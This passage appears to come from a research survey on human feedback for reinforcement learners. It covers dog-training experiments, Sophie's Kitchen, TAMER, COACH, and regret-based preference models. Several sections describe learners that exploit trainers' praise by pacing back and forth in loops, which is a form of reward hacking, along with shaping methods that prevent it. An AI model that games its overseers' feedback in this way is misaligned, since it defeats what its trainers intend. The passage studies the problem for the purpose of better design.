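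That result fits the message hypothesis less well. Ho and colleagues point out that trainers still gave about 0.43 for each correct step along the path, and that other loops may have remained. A trainer who wanted to remove the incentive could also have done so much faster. The decline may have had nothing to do with incentives, since people often praise a learner less once it has mastered something.

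### When the dog really does want treats

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learners responded to the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, who trained a learner for ten days of up to ten steps each, using five buttons instead of a slider. The researchers assigned 30 people to each of six algorithms, four of which maximised feedback and two of which interpreted it as a message.

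The first experiment used dogs that took a random step 20% of the time. The second removed the random steps so that trainers could see more clearly what the dog had learned. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud across a white carpet.

Before testing people, Ho and colleagues used simulated trainers to check that every algorithm in the first experiment could learn the task. One trainer gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for stepping into the garden or going backwards. All six algorithms learned the route from this trainer, including those that treat feedback as messages. The other trainer also praised each step along the path, which worked well mainly for the algorithms that treat feedback as messages.

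People behaved more like the second trainer. In all three experiments, they were much more likely to get a learner to the goal in four or six steps if it treated feedback as a message. Algorithms that maximised feedback generally learned to stay on the path, but many then walked up and down it to collect praise. People tended to have more trouble training the algorithms that were better at maximising feedback.

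The trainers didn't adapt. If they had recognised that the dog was exploiting them, they should have cut the rewards for the steps before the last one. In the first two experiments, the researchers found no overall difference between the rewards that maximisers and message-readers received for these steps (p = 0.86 and p = 0.36), and in the third they found no detectable difference among the six algorithms. Rewards declined slightly over the ten days, but no faster for the learners that were exploiting the trainers. The few differences were the opposite of what adaptation would produce. In the first experiment, trainers were slightly more generous to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at finding loops.

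Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments as messages. The experiments establish that people's feedback suits a learner that reads it as a message and fails with one that tries to maximise it, but it's less clear what the trainers believed. Ho and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, who know that their learner maximises reward. A trainer could think of a treat as an incentive and fail to foresee the loop, much as participants in the bargaining study may have failed to work out what an AI that answers offers would do with their refusals.

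Trainers may not correct that mistake even after watching the dog pace up and down for days, because a pacing dog can also look confused and in need of encouragement. The researchers never told trainers how the dog used their feedback, so the experiments show what people assume by default. An obvious follow-up would be to tell half of the trainers that the dog will do whatever earns it the most treats. If those trainers still praised every step, poor planning would be the likelier explanation, because they would no longer have a reason to expect the dog to read praise as a message.

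### Rewards that cannot create a loop

A designer who wants to reward progress can do it safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best way to do it. The designer gives each position a number, called its potential and written Φ, and then adds a reward for each move equal to

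F = γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

This is potential-based shaping. In the three-step example, the potential can be set to −2 times the number of steps left, so it rises from −6 at the start to 0 in the house. With γ = 0.95, the three forward steps receive rewards of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. A step back receives −1.8 from the last tile before the house and −1.7 from the tile before that.

| What the dog does | Total with +2 and −1 | Total with potential-based rewards |
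|---|---|---|
| Walks straight into the house | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Steps forward and back at the start for ever | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Walks to the last tile and paces there for ever | 12.2 | 6.0 |

The totals in the last column are equal because each move takes away the potential that the previous move added, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting position. The extra rewards therefore favour no route, and only the task's own reward determines which is best. If the house contains food worth 1 to the dog, walking in totals 6.9 and pacing still totals 6.0. The extra rewards are still useful because they give a dog that hasn't found the food yet an early hint about which way to go.

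Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary. Any other kind of extra reward can teach a learner the wrong behavior in some task, unless the designer knows more about how that task works.

The safe rewards look close to those the trainer was already giving, but with a larger penalty for going back. But the right amounts depend on where the dog is and how much it cares about the future, which the trainer doesn't know. People don't seem to calibrate feedback this finely. In the first dog experiment, 79% of responses fell almost exactly on one of the slider's five labelled points.

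In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) add that the trainer's work grows quickly as the task gets bigger. Every reward for progress needs matching punishments for all the ways of undoing that progress, and the trainer has to watch for each of them. Potential-based rewards also can't tell the dog that walking on the path is fine in either direction, which is what the 16 path-rewarders wanted to do. When γ is close to 1, the rewards for a step forward and the same step back must nearly cancel.

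The people in the experiments could have trained the dog without any of this, since the first simulated trainer succeeded by rewarding the dog only at the house. They didn't find this simpler solution either, which suggests that they weren't looking for a set of incentives that would work.

### Why a message can teach more than a treat

*Social is special* argues that people are right to treat feedback as communication, because a learner can get more out of a message than out of an incentive. If a child shares toys only to earn a father's praise, the sharing should stop when the father leaves the room. If the child takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, the sharing can continue, and the child may discover other benefits, such as lasting friendships.

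A learner can also use a message to learn about actions it hasn't tried. For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing on a chair beside a kitchen counter with a knife on it. A toddler who only wants to avoid scolding learns not to climb on the chair, but one who wonders why she was scolded may work out that the knife is the problem and leave it alone even when she can reach it another way.

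There is little good evidence that many species teach their young with rewards and punishments, though biologists expected to find it. Ho and colleagues use this argument to suggest why: such teaching is worthwhile only when the learner can recognise that someone is trying to communicate and work out what they mean, which humans do unusually well.

The evidence that human learners treat praise this way is mostly indirect. It comes largely from research on how children imitate other people, and the authors acknowledge that few studies have tested the same abilities with rewards and punishments. In one study they cite that did use rewards, children who got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards stopped. A child who only wanted stickers should have given up the vegetable. But the children may simply have got used to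 the taste from eating more of it while the rewards lasted.

People taking revenge are a closer parallel to the trainers. According to the 2019 paper, studies by Gollwitzer, Funk and others found that people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood the punishment as a message. Similarly, someone in the bargaining experiments who rejects $2 from an AI may be telling it that the offer is unfair, without having calculated how the refusal will change its next offer.

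Ho and colleagues point out that the two uses of feedback aren't entirely separate. If a treat were an arbitrary signal, trainers could just as easily use treats to mean "wrong" and shocks to mean "right". Nobody would find that natural, so a treat seems to mean "right" because it is pleasant.

### Learners that read feedback as a message

If people don't adapt their feedback to the learner, designers can change the learner instead, and one simple way is to make it short-sighted. TAMER, described earlier, doesn't plan ahead, so the total reward from repeating a loop doesn't affect its choices. The drawback is that a short-sighted learner can't use information about the goal to work out the steps that lead there.

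The alternative is to build a learner that interprets rewards as messages. Besides their own results, Ho and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which people found such learners easier to teach. Such a learner can also cope with many of the trainers who praised any step on the path. If a dog gets a treat for a forward step and praise for the step back from the same tile, the forward step is still 2.7 times as likely to be the right one under the formula given earlier. The learner goes wrong only if the trainer rewards both steps equally or rewards the wrong one more.

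A learner that treats rewards as messages has to assume something about what its trainer wants to teach, and a more elaborate assumption can slow training even if it seems sensible. The 2019 experiments included two such learners. One initially favored none of the 2,592 rules its trainer might want to teach. The other considered only 398 rules, because it assumed that trainers want the learner to reach or avoid certain tiles. At first, this assumption led it to treat the path as a destination, and people generally took longer to train it than the first learner.

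Milli and Dragan studied the general form of this risk. A literal robot assumes it is watching a literal person, who simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic person, who is trying to teach it.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which doesn't know whether it may cross the grass, sees a person walk on the pavement. A literal person who may use either would choose the pavement half the time, so a literal robot that started with even odds still gives grass a one in three chance of being allowed. A pedagogic robot reasons that a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, and so rules it out. If the person wasn't trying to teach anything, the pedagogic robot has become certain because of a choice the person would have made half the time even if grass were allowed.

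The proof ranks all four pairings by the payoff that person and robot share. From best to worst, with ties possible, they are:

1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

A designer who builds a pedagogic robot therefore risks the worst pairing for a chance at the best. With a literal robot, the result falls between the two whatever the person does.

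The pedagogic robot did not beat the literal one in the test on real people's routes described earlier, and the 30% of would-be teachers who behaved more like literal people are only part of the reason. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

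Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Predicting what people do is a different task from inferring what they want. Suppose that people with one objective take route 1 or route 2, and people with another take route 2 or route 3. Taking route 1 or route 3 reveals a person's objective, however often people take those routes, so only the model's accuracy about route 2 affects the inference. A model can therefore predict behaviour better overall but infer objectives worse, because it is less accurate about route 2.

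These results concern demonstrations and don't carry over directly to praise. A person who demonstrates a route may just be trying to get somewhere, but a trainer who presses the "praise" button gains nothing except its effect on the dog. Praise therefore has no equivalent of the literal person, who isn't thinking about the learner. So the results are not a reason to return to feedback-maximising learners, which fail with most people's feedback.

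A learner that treats rewards as messages should perhaps read them literally. The proof covers any situation in which the person and the robot want the same thing. A trainer who just marks each step right or wrong could be called literal, while a subtler trainer would choose each mark for what the learner will conclude from it. By the proof's reasoning, a learner that expects literal marks is the safer design, though nobody has shown that it would also do better with real trainers' praise.

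Milli and Dragan suggest building simple robots that people find easy to teach. With the simulated dog, designers could first tell trainers that the dog takes praise to mean "that was the right step", then check whether the people who rewarded every step on the path stop praising it for walking away from the house.

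## Training step by step: what the trainer thinks the learner already knows

People who trained the simulated dogs rarely changed their feedback when a dog exploited that feedback. But trainers do keep revising their estimate of how much a learner knows, and that estimate affects how they judge its actions. A trainer who expects little may praise a clumsy move that another, who thinks the learner should know better, would scold.

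### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported what they believed was the first study of how people try to teach a reinforcement learner. Eighteen people played Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt.

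Participants dragged the mouse to send Sophie a score between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what the score was about. They couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could later bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching it the task.

Many participants rewarded Sophie for things it had not yet done. Fifteen of the 18 attached rewards to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object scores to the last object Sophie had used. The instructions described the scores as feedback, but they also invited people to click on an object to show Sophie what they were talking about. This may have encouraged people to use scores to point at objects.

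Sophie's algorithm, Q-learning, had no way to use a reward as a hint about what to do next. It keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each situation, and after every action it moves the estimate for that action 30% of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just turned to face the shelf. If the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to suggest picking it up, the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero.

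Participants also praised Sophie more than they blamed it. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped scolding because Sophie showed no immediate reaction and seemed to ignore them. Some of the praise was probably meant as encouragement, because participants used the main channel less for that purpose when the researchers later gave them a separate button for motivating Sophie.

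The number of scores trainers gave per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. They attribute the rise to a change in trainers' mental model of Sophie. A Q-learner explores fairly randomly, and its progress often becomes visible only when it starts again after a failure. Several participants said they eventually realised their feedback was working and then gave more of it. This timing doesn't suit the algorithm, which benefits more from early rewards.

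The rise may also have happened because people became quicker with the mouse or found more to praise as Sophie improved. The scores attached to objects are better evidence of changing beliefs. Many people tried these scores at first and later stopped, and some explained that the scores "did not seem to be working". These people were right, because the algorithm ignored which object a person clicked.

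### Taking hints and showing doubt

In a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave Sophie a way to take hints. As *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes, a trainer could now right-click on an object, and Sophie would choose an action that involved it. Ordinary scores still applied to the action Sophie had just taken. With the hints, Sophie needed fewer actions to learn the task and failed less often along the way.

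Thomaz then made Sophie's uncertainty visible. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions it rated about equally highly. It might glance at the flour, the bowl and the spoon when it was unsure, but only at the bowl when it had a clear favourite. Trainers who saw these glances gave 48% of their hints when Sophie had at least three options, compared with 36% for trainers who didn't see them. The share they gave when Sophie had three options or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The two categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

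People therefore gave more hints when Sophie needed them, but they may not have been interpreting its gaze. Each glance also gave them another second to click, so they had the most time to help when Sophie was most uncertain. The statistical evidence is also modest: Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and the more common two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.055.

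A third change made Sophie respond visibly to blame. When a trainer sent a score below −0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. In a test with 97 people online, this cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4. The team brought its experiments together in a 2008 article, *Teachable robots*. *Sophie’s Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab summary of the project, recommends that an agent show its trainer what it is about to do, because trainers change their rewards as their beliefs about the agent change.

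### The same step, praised or scolded

In Sophie's Kitchen, the learner's behaviour and the trainer's beliefs changed together, so it is hard to say which affected the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues separated the two in 2017 by having people judge the same step after forming different impressions of the learner.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them that the dog's earlier training had left it "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles. Alright dogs avoided the green tiles but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

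Each person then watched the dog make three trips and gave feedback after every step, on a slider from −50 to +50. On the first two trips, the dog behaved as the researchers had described. On the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people judged its first step.

| How the dog had behaved before | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
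| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback in the "bad" group was reliably more positive than in either other group (p < 0.01 for both), while the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups could be due to chance. MacGlashan and colleagues call this feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's current policy as well as its action.

Participants may have praised the detour because it looked good after two trips across the green tiles, rather than to steer the dog. They had also read a description of the dog and watched it behave that way, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. In each case, a designer who wants to learn from the feedback has the same problem, because people don't always give the same action the same score.

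Beliefs about how good a learner is may matter more in this kind of training than beliefs about whether it is learning. In 2012, Knox and others compared people who thought they were teaching an agent with people who thought they were critiquing a fixed performance. The two groups gave much the same feedback, according to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues. In the bargaining experiments, by contrast, hearing that an AI was learning led people to reject more offers.

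### Why praise can make TAMER forget

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, present TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) as part of an effort to let non-technical people teach agents new tasks. TAMER always picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, and it assumes that a given action deserves the same feedback throughout training.

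TAMER can learn the wrong action when trainers praise a learner less as it improves. Suppose a robot trained with TAMER has to choose between staying where it is and moving forward. After enthusiastic praise, it predicts a score of 5 for staying and 4 for moving. It correctly stays, but the trainer gives it only +1. If TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards the new score, the prediction for staying drops to 3, so the robot moves forward next time even though the trainer praised it for staying.

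MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying, and it then moved forward.

### COACH and the advantage of an action

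The same researchers designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who judge a learner relative to what it usually does. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over all the actions available, weighted by how often the current policy chooses them. A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the learner usually does.

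The right feedback for an action depends on what the dog currently does. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 0 to the trainer, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. If the dog always crosses the green tiles, V is 0 and the detour's advantage is +6. If it always takes the detour, V is 6 and the detour's advantage is 0. If it always takes the shortest permitted route, V is 10 and the detour's advantage is −4.

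Advantage also explains why praise fades. As the dog takes the best route more often, V approaches 10 and the advantage of that route approaches zero, so a trainer who follows the formula will gradually stop praising the dog for taking it.

The formula doesn't fully match what people did in the experiment. It predicts neutral feedback for an alright dog that takes its usual detour, but people scolded this dog at least as harshly as the good dog that had got worse. Perhaps they lost patience with a dog that kept repeating its mistake, or partly judged it against the perfect route.

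After each piece of feedback f, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is how fast that probability changes as θ changes. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying its common actions more often than its rare ones.

Suppose the dog chooses between the detour and the green tiles, and a single number θ sets the probability of the detour at 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0 this probability is 50%, and ∇π/π is 0.5. With α = 1, if the dog takes the detour and the trainer gives +1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of the detour rises to 62%. Feedback of −1 would instead lower it from 50% to 38%. A small reward changes the probability only slightly, but always in the right direction, so COACH avoids the failure that MacGlashan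 and colleagues provoked in TAMER.

COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, as long as the feedback matches the advantage on average. This still holds if the trainer adds the same amount to the score of every action in a given situation. A trainer who is generous with everything, as Sophie's trainers tended to be, therefore does no lasting harm.

The same reasoning covers some mistaken beliefs. A trainer who still thinks the dog is bad after it has become good will give the detour +6 instead of −4, but should also give the best route +10 instead of 0, so on average the dog still moves towards the best route. But if the trainer says "good dog" equally warmly for both, the dog has no reason to prefer either. A trainer who is wrong about what the learner will do next can cause more damage, because that mistake can change which step looks best.

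On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and varied the praise to suit it. Ordinary trainers without that knowledge might get worse results.

### What silence means

COACH doesn't change the policy when the trainer gives no feedback. This wastes information if the trainer's silence means something. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong.

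Loftin and colleagues studied trainers' silence in 2014 with an online game in which people trained a dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right towards it. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions by whether people usually responded to right and wrong moves. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded right moves and said nothing about wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they usually responded only to wrong moves, and in three they were mostly silent.

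The researchers describe a trainer with three numbers. ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges a move, μ₊ is the chance of staying silent after a move that seems right, and μ₋ is the chance of staying silent after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a right move, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong move.

Suppose the dog has no idea which of its four moves is right, so it gives each a 25% chance of being right. It tries one and hears nothing. The table shows what it should conclude about that move when ε = 0.2.

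| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right move | Silence after a wrong move | Chance the move was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% | 74% | 10% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% | 26% | 49% |

A learner that doesn't know its trainer's habits can work them out from situations where explicit feedback has already shown it the right move. If the dog has learned to run up when a rat appears at the top of the field, it can look back at its earlier mistakes there. If the trainer mostly stayed silent after those mistakes, the trainer probably gives rewards but not punishments, so silence in other situations suggests the move was wrong.

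Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) assumed that trainers respond to nearly everything, so it learned nothing from silence. I-SABL inferred each trainer's habits. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical rewards. In the second, which had more experienced dog trainers, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only the second comparison shows the value of interpreting silence, and its sample was small because just 26 of the 43 participants finished training at least one dog.

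Silence can also mean that the trainer thinks the learner already knows the move. I-SABL can misinterpret this kind of silence because it assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. For the mostly rewarding trainer in the table, a treat is four times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, while silence is 2.8 times as likely after a wrong one. Four silences therefore slightly outweigh three treats. If the trainer stops giving treats because the dog has mastered a move, a learner that treats the trainer's habits as known may conclude that the move was wrong. I-SABL would update its estimate of those habits as the silences accumulated, but it might then misinterpret earlier silences that did mean "wrong".

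A learner could tell these silences apart only if it knew what the trainer thinks it has mastered. A designer could ask the trainer, or add a button that means "you know this now".

### Showing trainers what the learner knows

Designers can also try to keep the trainer's beliefs accurate. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins by showing it examples. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Everyone first taught the task without any signals from the learner. They then taught it again, and this time, before they placed each object, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted they would choose.

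The effect of the signals depended on what was wrong with the learner. Some learners began with a strong belief that everything goes in the nearest bin. When people could see this mistake, they gave more examples from the outer ring and the learner did better. Other learners could not perceive shape, so they could never master the outer ring. The signals led people to give these learners more examples, which made their performance worse, but people understood more accurately what the learner could do. For learners that began with no preference, the signals improved people's understanding but not the results.

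Only one of the three kinds of learner did better with the signals. The signals always came second, so people might have improved through practice, but practice should have helped with all three kinds.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with a real robot and 17 students. The robot turned its head towards the bin it expected the student to choose, and the researchers deliberately didn't explain why. Only nine students understood. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to acknowledge the example. The robot learned better on the second attempt only with the nine who had understood. The groups are small, and these nine may have been better teachers anyway. But about half the students misread the signal, so it isn't enough by itself, and a one-sentence explanation might have helped more than a better head movement.

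A learner's signals may be most useful when something has gone wrong. Thomaz had 21 people teach a robot called Leonardo the names of three buttons. One version of Leonardo looked where people pointed and showed when it was confused, while the other gave few such cues. In sessions with at least two errors, people needed an average of 65 seconds to teach the expressive version and 250 seconds to teach the other. In sessions with one error or none, the expressive version took longer to teach, at 41 seconds compared with 25.

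People can often see how well a learner is doing without any special signals. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, interviewed nine people and then surveyed 34 others as they watched videos of reinforcement learners in training. The survey used a simulated cleaning robot that had the same basic type of algorithm as Sophie, and a robot arm that had a more modern one. Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its actual progress.

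Participants were less reliable about how the robots learned. Hilpert and colleagues sorted participants' comments into four themes: the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Participants often described something like human deliberation, such as planning a route or weighing expected outcomes. They described random choices or trial and error less often, although much of a reinforcement learner's early behaviour works that way. In the interviews, one person thought the learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its rewards did not depend on safety.

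Watching a learner may therefore correct a trainer's beliefs about its skill but not about how it uses praise. That would fit the earlier experiments in which people kept praising a pacing dog. Hilpert and colleagues suggest explaining a learner's real goals in terms people already use, so that trainers don't accidentally reward loops like this pacing. Their participants only watched the robots, so the study can't show whether such an explanation would change people's feedback.

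## Choosing between two clips of behaviour: what the rater thinks comes next

Raters who compare short clips rarely see how things turn out. For example, a rater might compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car swerves away with only a scrape. Most people would prefer the second clip, because they can guess what is about to happen in the first.

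The usual comparison formula ignores the rater's guess about what comes next. It adds up the rewards inside each clip, so the clip of the car about to crash scores higher because the car hasn't hit anything yet. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proposes a formula that also accounts for where each clip begins and ends. Researchers still use the older formula, for example in *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on learning from comparisons.

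### Two formulas, two predictions

Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and two clips both start 4 steps from a goal. In clip A, a robot takes 3 steps towards the goal and ends 1 step away. In clip B, it takes 3 steps away from the goal and ends 7 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the sum-of-rewards formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one.

Knox and colleagues instead score each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

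regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the highest total reward a robot could still earn from a given position.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | −4 | −4 |
| Rewards in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Best possible total after the clip | −1 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The chance of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 0))), or about 99.8%. This figure depends on how much a step matters to the rater. If the penalty per step were only 0.1, the difference in regret would be 0.6 and the chance of choosing A would fall to 65%. The sum-of-rewards formula gives 50% in both cases.

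When luck plays a part, regret depends on the decisions in a clip, not on their results. It is the negative of the total advantage of the clip's actions, measured against the best possible policy, whereas COACH measures advantage against the learner's usual behaviour. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, clips of someone buying a winning ticket and a losing one have the same regret, even though the winning clip has a higher sum of rewards.

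### What people chose in a delivery game

To compare the formulas, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game or preferred to hit a sheep, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

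The regret formula predicted these choices better than the sum-of-rewards formula, though neither did very well. Their average errors were 0.57 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.69 is no better than guessing. Always giving the option people picked a 57% chance would produce about the same error as the regret formula, and always giving it a 54% chance would produce about the same error as the sum-of-rewards formula.

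In a more direct test, using pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to choose the van that had improved its position more (correlations of at least 0.3). This is good evidence that people consider where a clip ends, but it doesn't show that they compare the clip with the best possible route. The researchers designed the game so that the best route was usually hard to see, and many participants were probably making a rough guess. *SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret formula assumes raters can judge how good each action is compared with the best one, and proposes a compromise between the two formulas that requires less knowledge.

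The choice of formula also affected how well a learner drove after training. With samples of about 20 to 90 human choices, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than the other formula. With samples of 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-perfect driving.

But the sum-of-rewards formula did this well only with extra comparisons, in which at least one van reached the destination or a sheep in fewer than three moves. Knox and colleagues collected these solely to improve the formula's results. Without them, the formula produced driving that was worse than moving at random.

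In the robot example, a rater who judges by regret finds no fault with a step towards the goal, but thinks a step away wastes two steps, because the robot has to walk back. A designer who assumes the rater is comparing sums of rewards could therefore fit a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake. Here the mistake does no harm by itself, because the fitted rewards equal the true reward of −1 per step plus the potential-based rewards described earlier, which don't change the best route.

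However, if all the clips have the same length, rewards of +2 and 0 predict the same choices as 0 and −2. A robot trained on +2 and 0 would step back and forth forever to collect the +2, like the pacing dog. The extra comparisons help rule this out because their clips have different lengths, so adding 2 to every step no longer raises both totals equally.

### When the rater's forecast is wrong

The regret formula assumes that raters know what the best behaviour is and how the world will respond to it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. In their formula, the rater scores a clip by

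rewards in the clip + V(end)

where V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, however mistaken. If the estimate is correct, as in the table above, clip A scores −4 and clip B scores −10, so the formula makes the same prediction as regret.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps that bring it closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the two steps, but someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right may prefer the single step.

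If a person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a designer who uses the regret formula will mistakenly conclude that the person finds something rewarding about moving left from the edge. The robot will then learn to walk into the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by having the learner estimate both the reward and the rater's forecast, then keep only the reward. The learner can tell the two apart because a square that is valuable in itself makes a clip more attractive whenever the robot passes through it, while a square from which the rater only expects a good future does so when the clip ends there. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the estimated reward ranks possible futures as the rater would, even if the rater's forecast is wrong. The proof assumes, among other things, that the rater expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually.

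They tested the method with two simulated raters and a five-by-five grid. Both raters wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but only one thought it could pass through walls. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from each rater's choices. To reach a typical error of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected for a larger grid. The simulated raters also followed the formula exactly, which real people won't do.

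### Optimists and pessimists about the agent

A rater's forecast also depends on what they think the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a clumsy one should go inland.

Suppose each clip lasts three minutes and each minute scores −1. When the clips end, the car on the cliff road is 2 minutes from its destination and the car on the inland road is 8 minutes away. Two raters both want a quick journey and think going over the cliff would be as bad as a 100-minute delay.

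The optimist expects the car to drive perfectly. This puts the cliff road ahead by 6, and the optimist chooses it 99.8% of the time. The pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that the car will go over the edge, which lowers the cliff road's expected score by 10. This puts the inland road ahead by 4, and the pessimist chooses it 98% of the time.

If half of the raters are optimists and half are pessimists, they will choose the cliff road 51% of the time overall. A designer who ignores their beliefs will conclude that people hardly care which road the car takes, even though each rater has a strong preference.

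Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about a car change people's choices. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. Each group had 46 people after screening. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

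People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen good driving about 65% of the time. The group that saw no video fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

A crash video might make people more nervous about driving in general, so the researchers also asked participants what skills the car needed to learn. GPT-4 rated how much concern about safety each answer expressed, and the ratings were higher for people who had seen the crashes. This suggests the video changed their opinion of the car, though general nervousness could produce the same answers.

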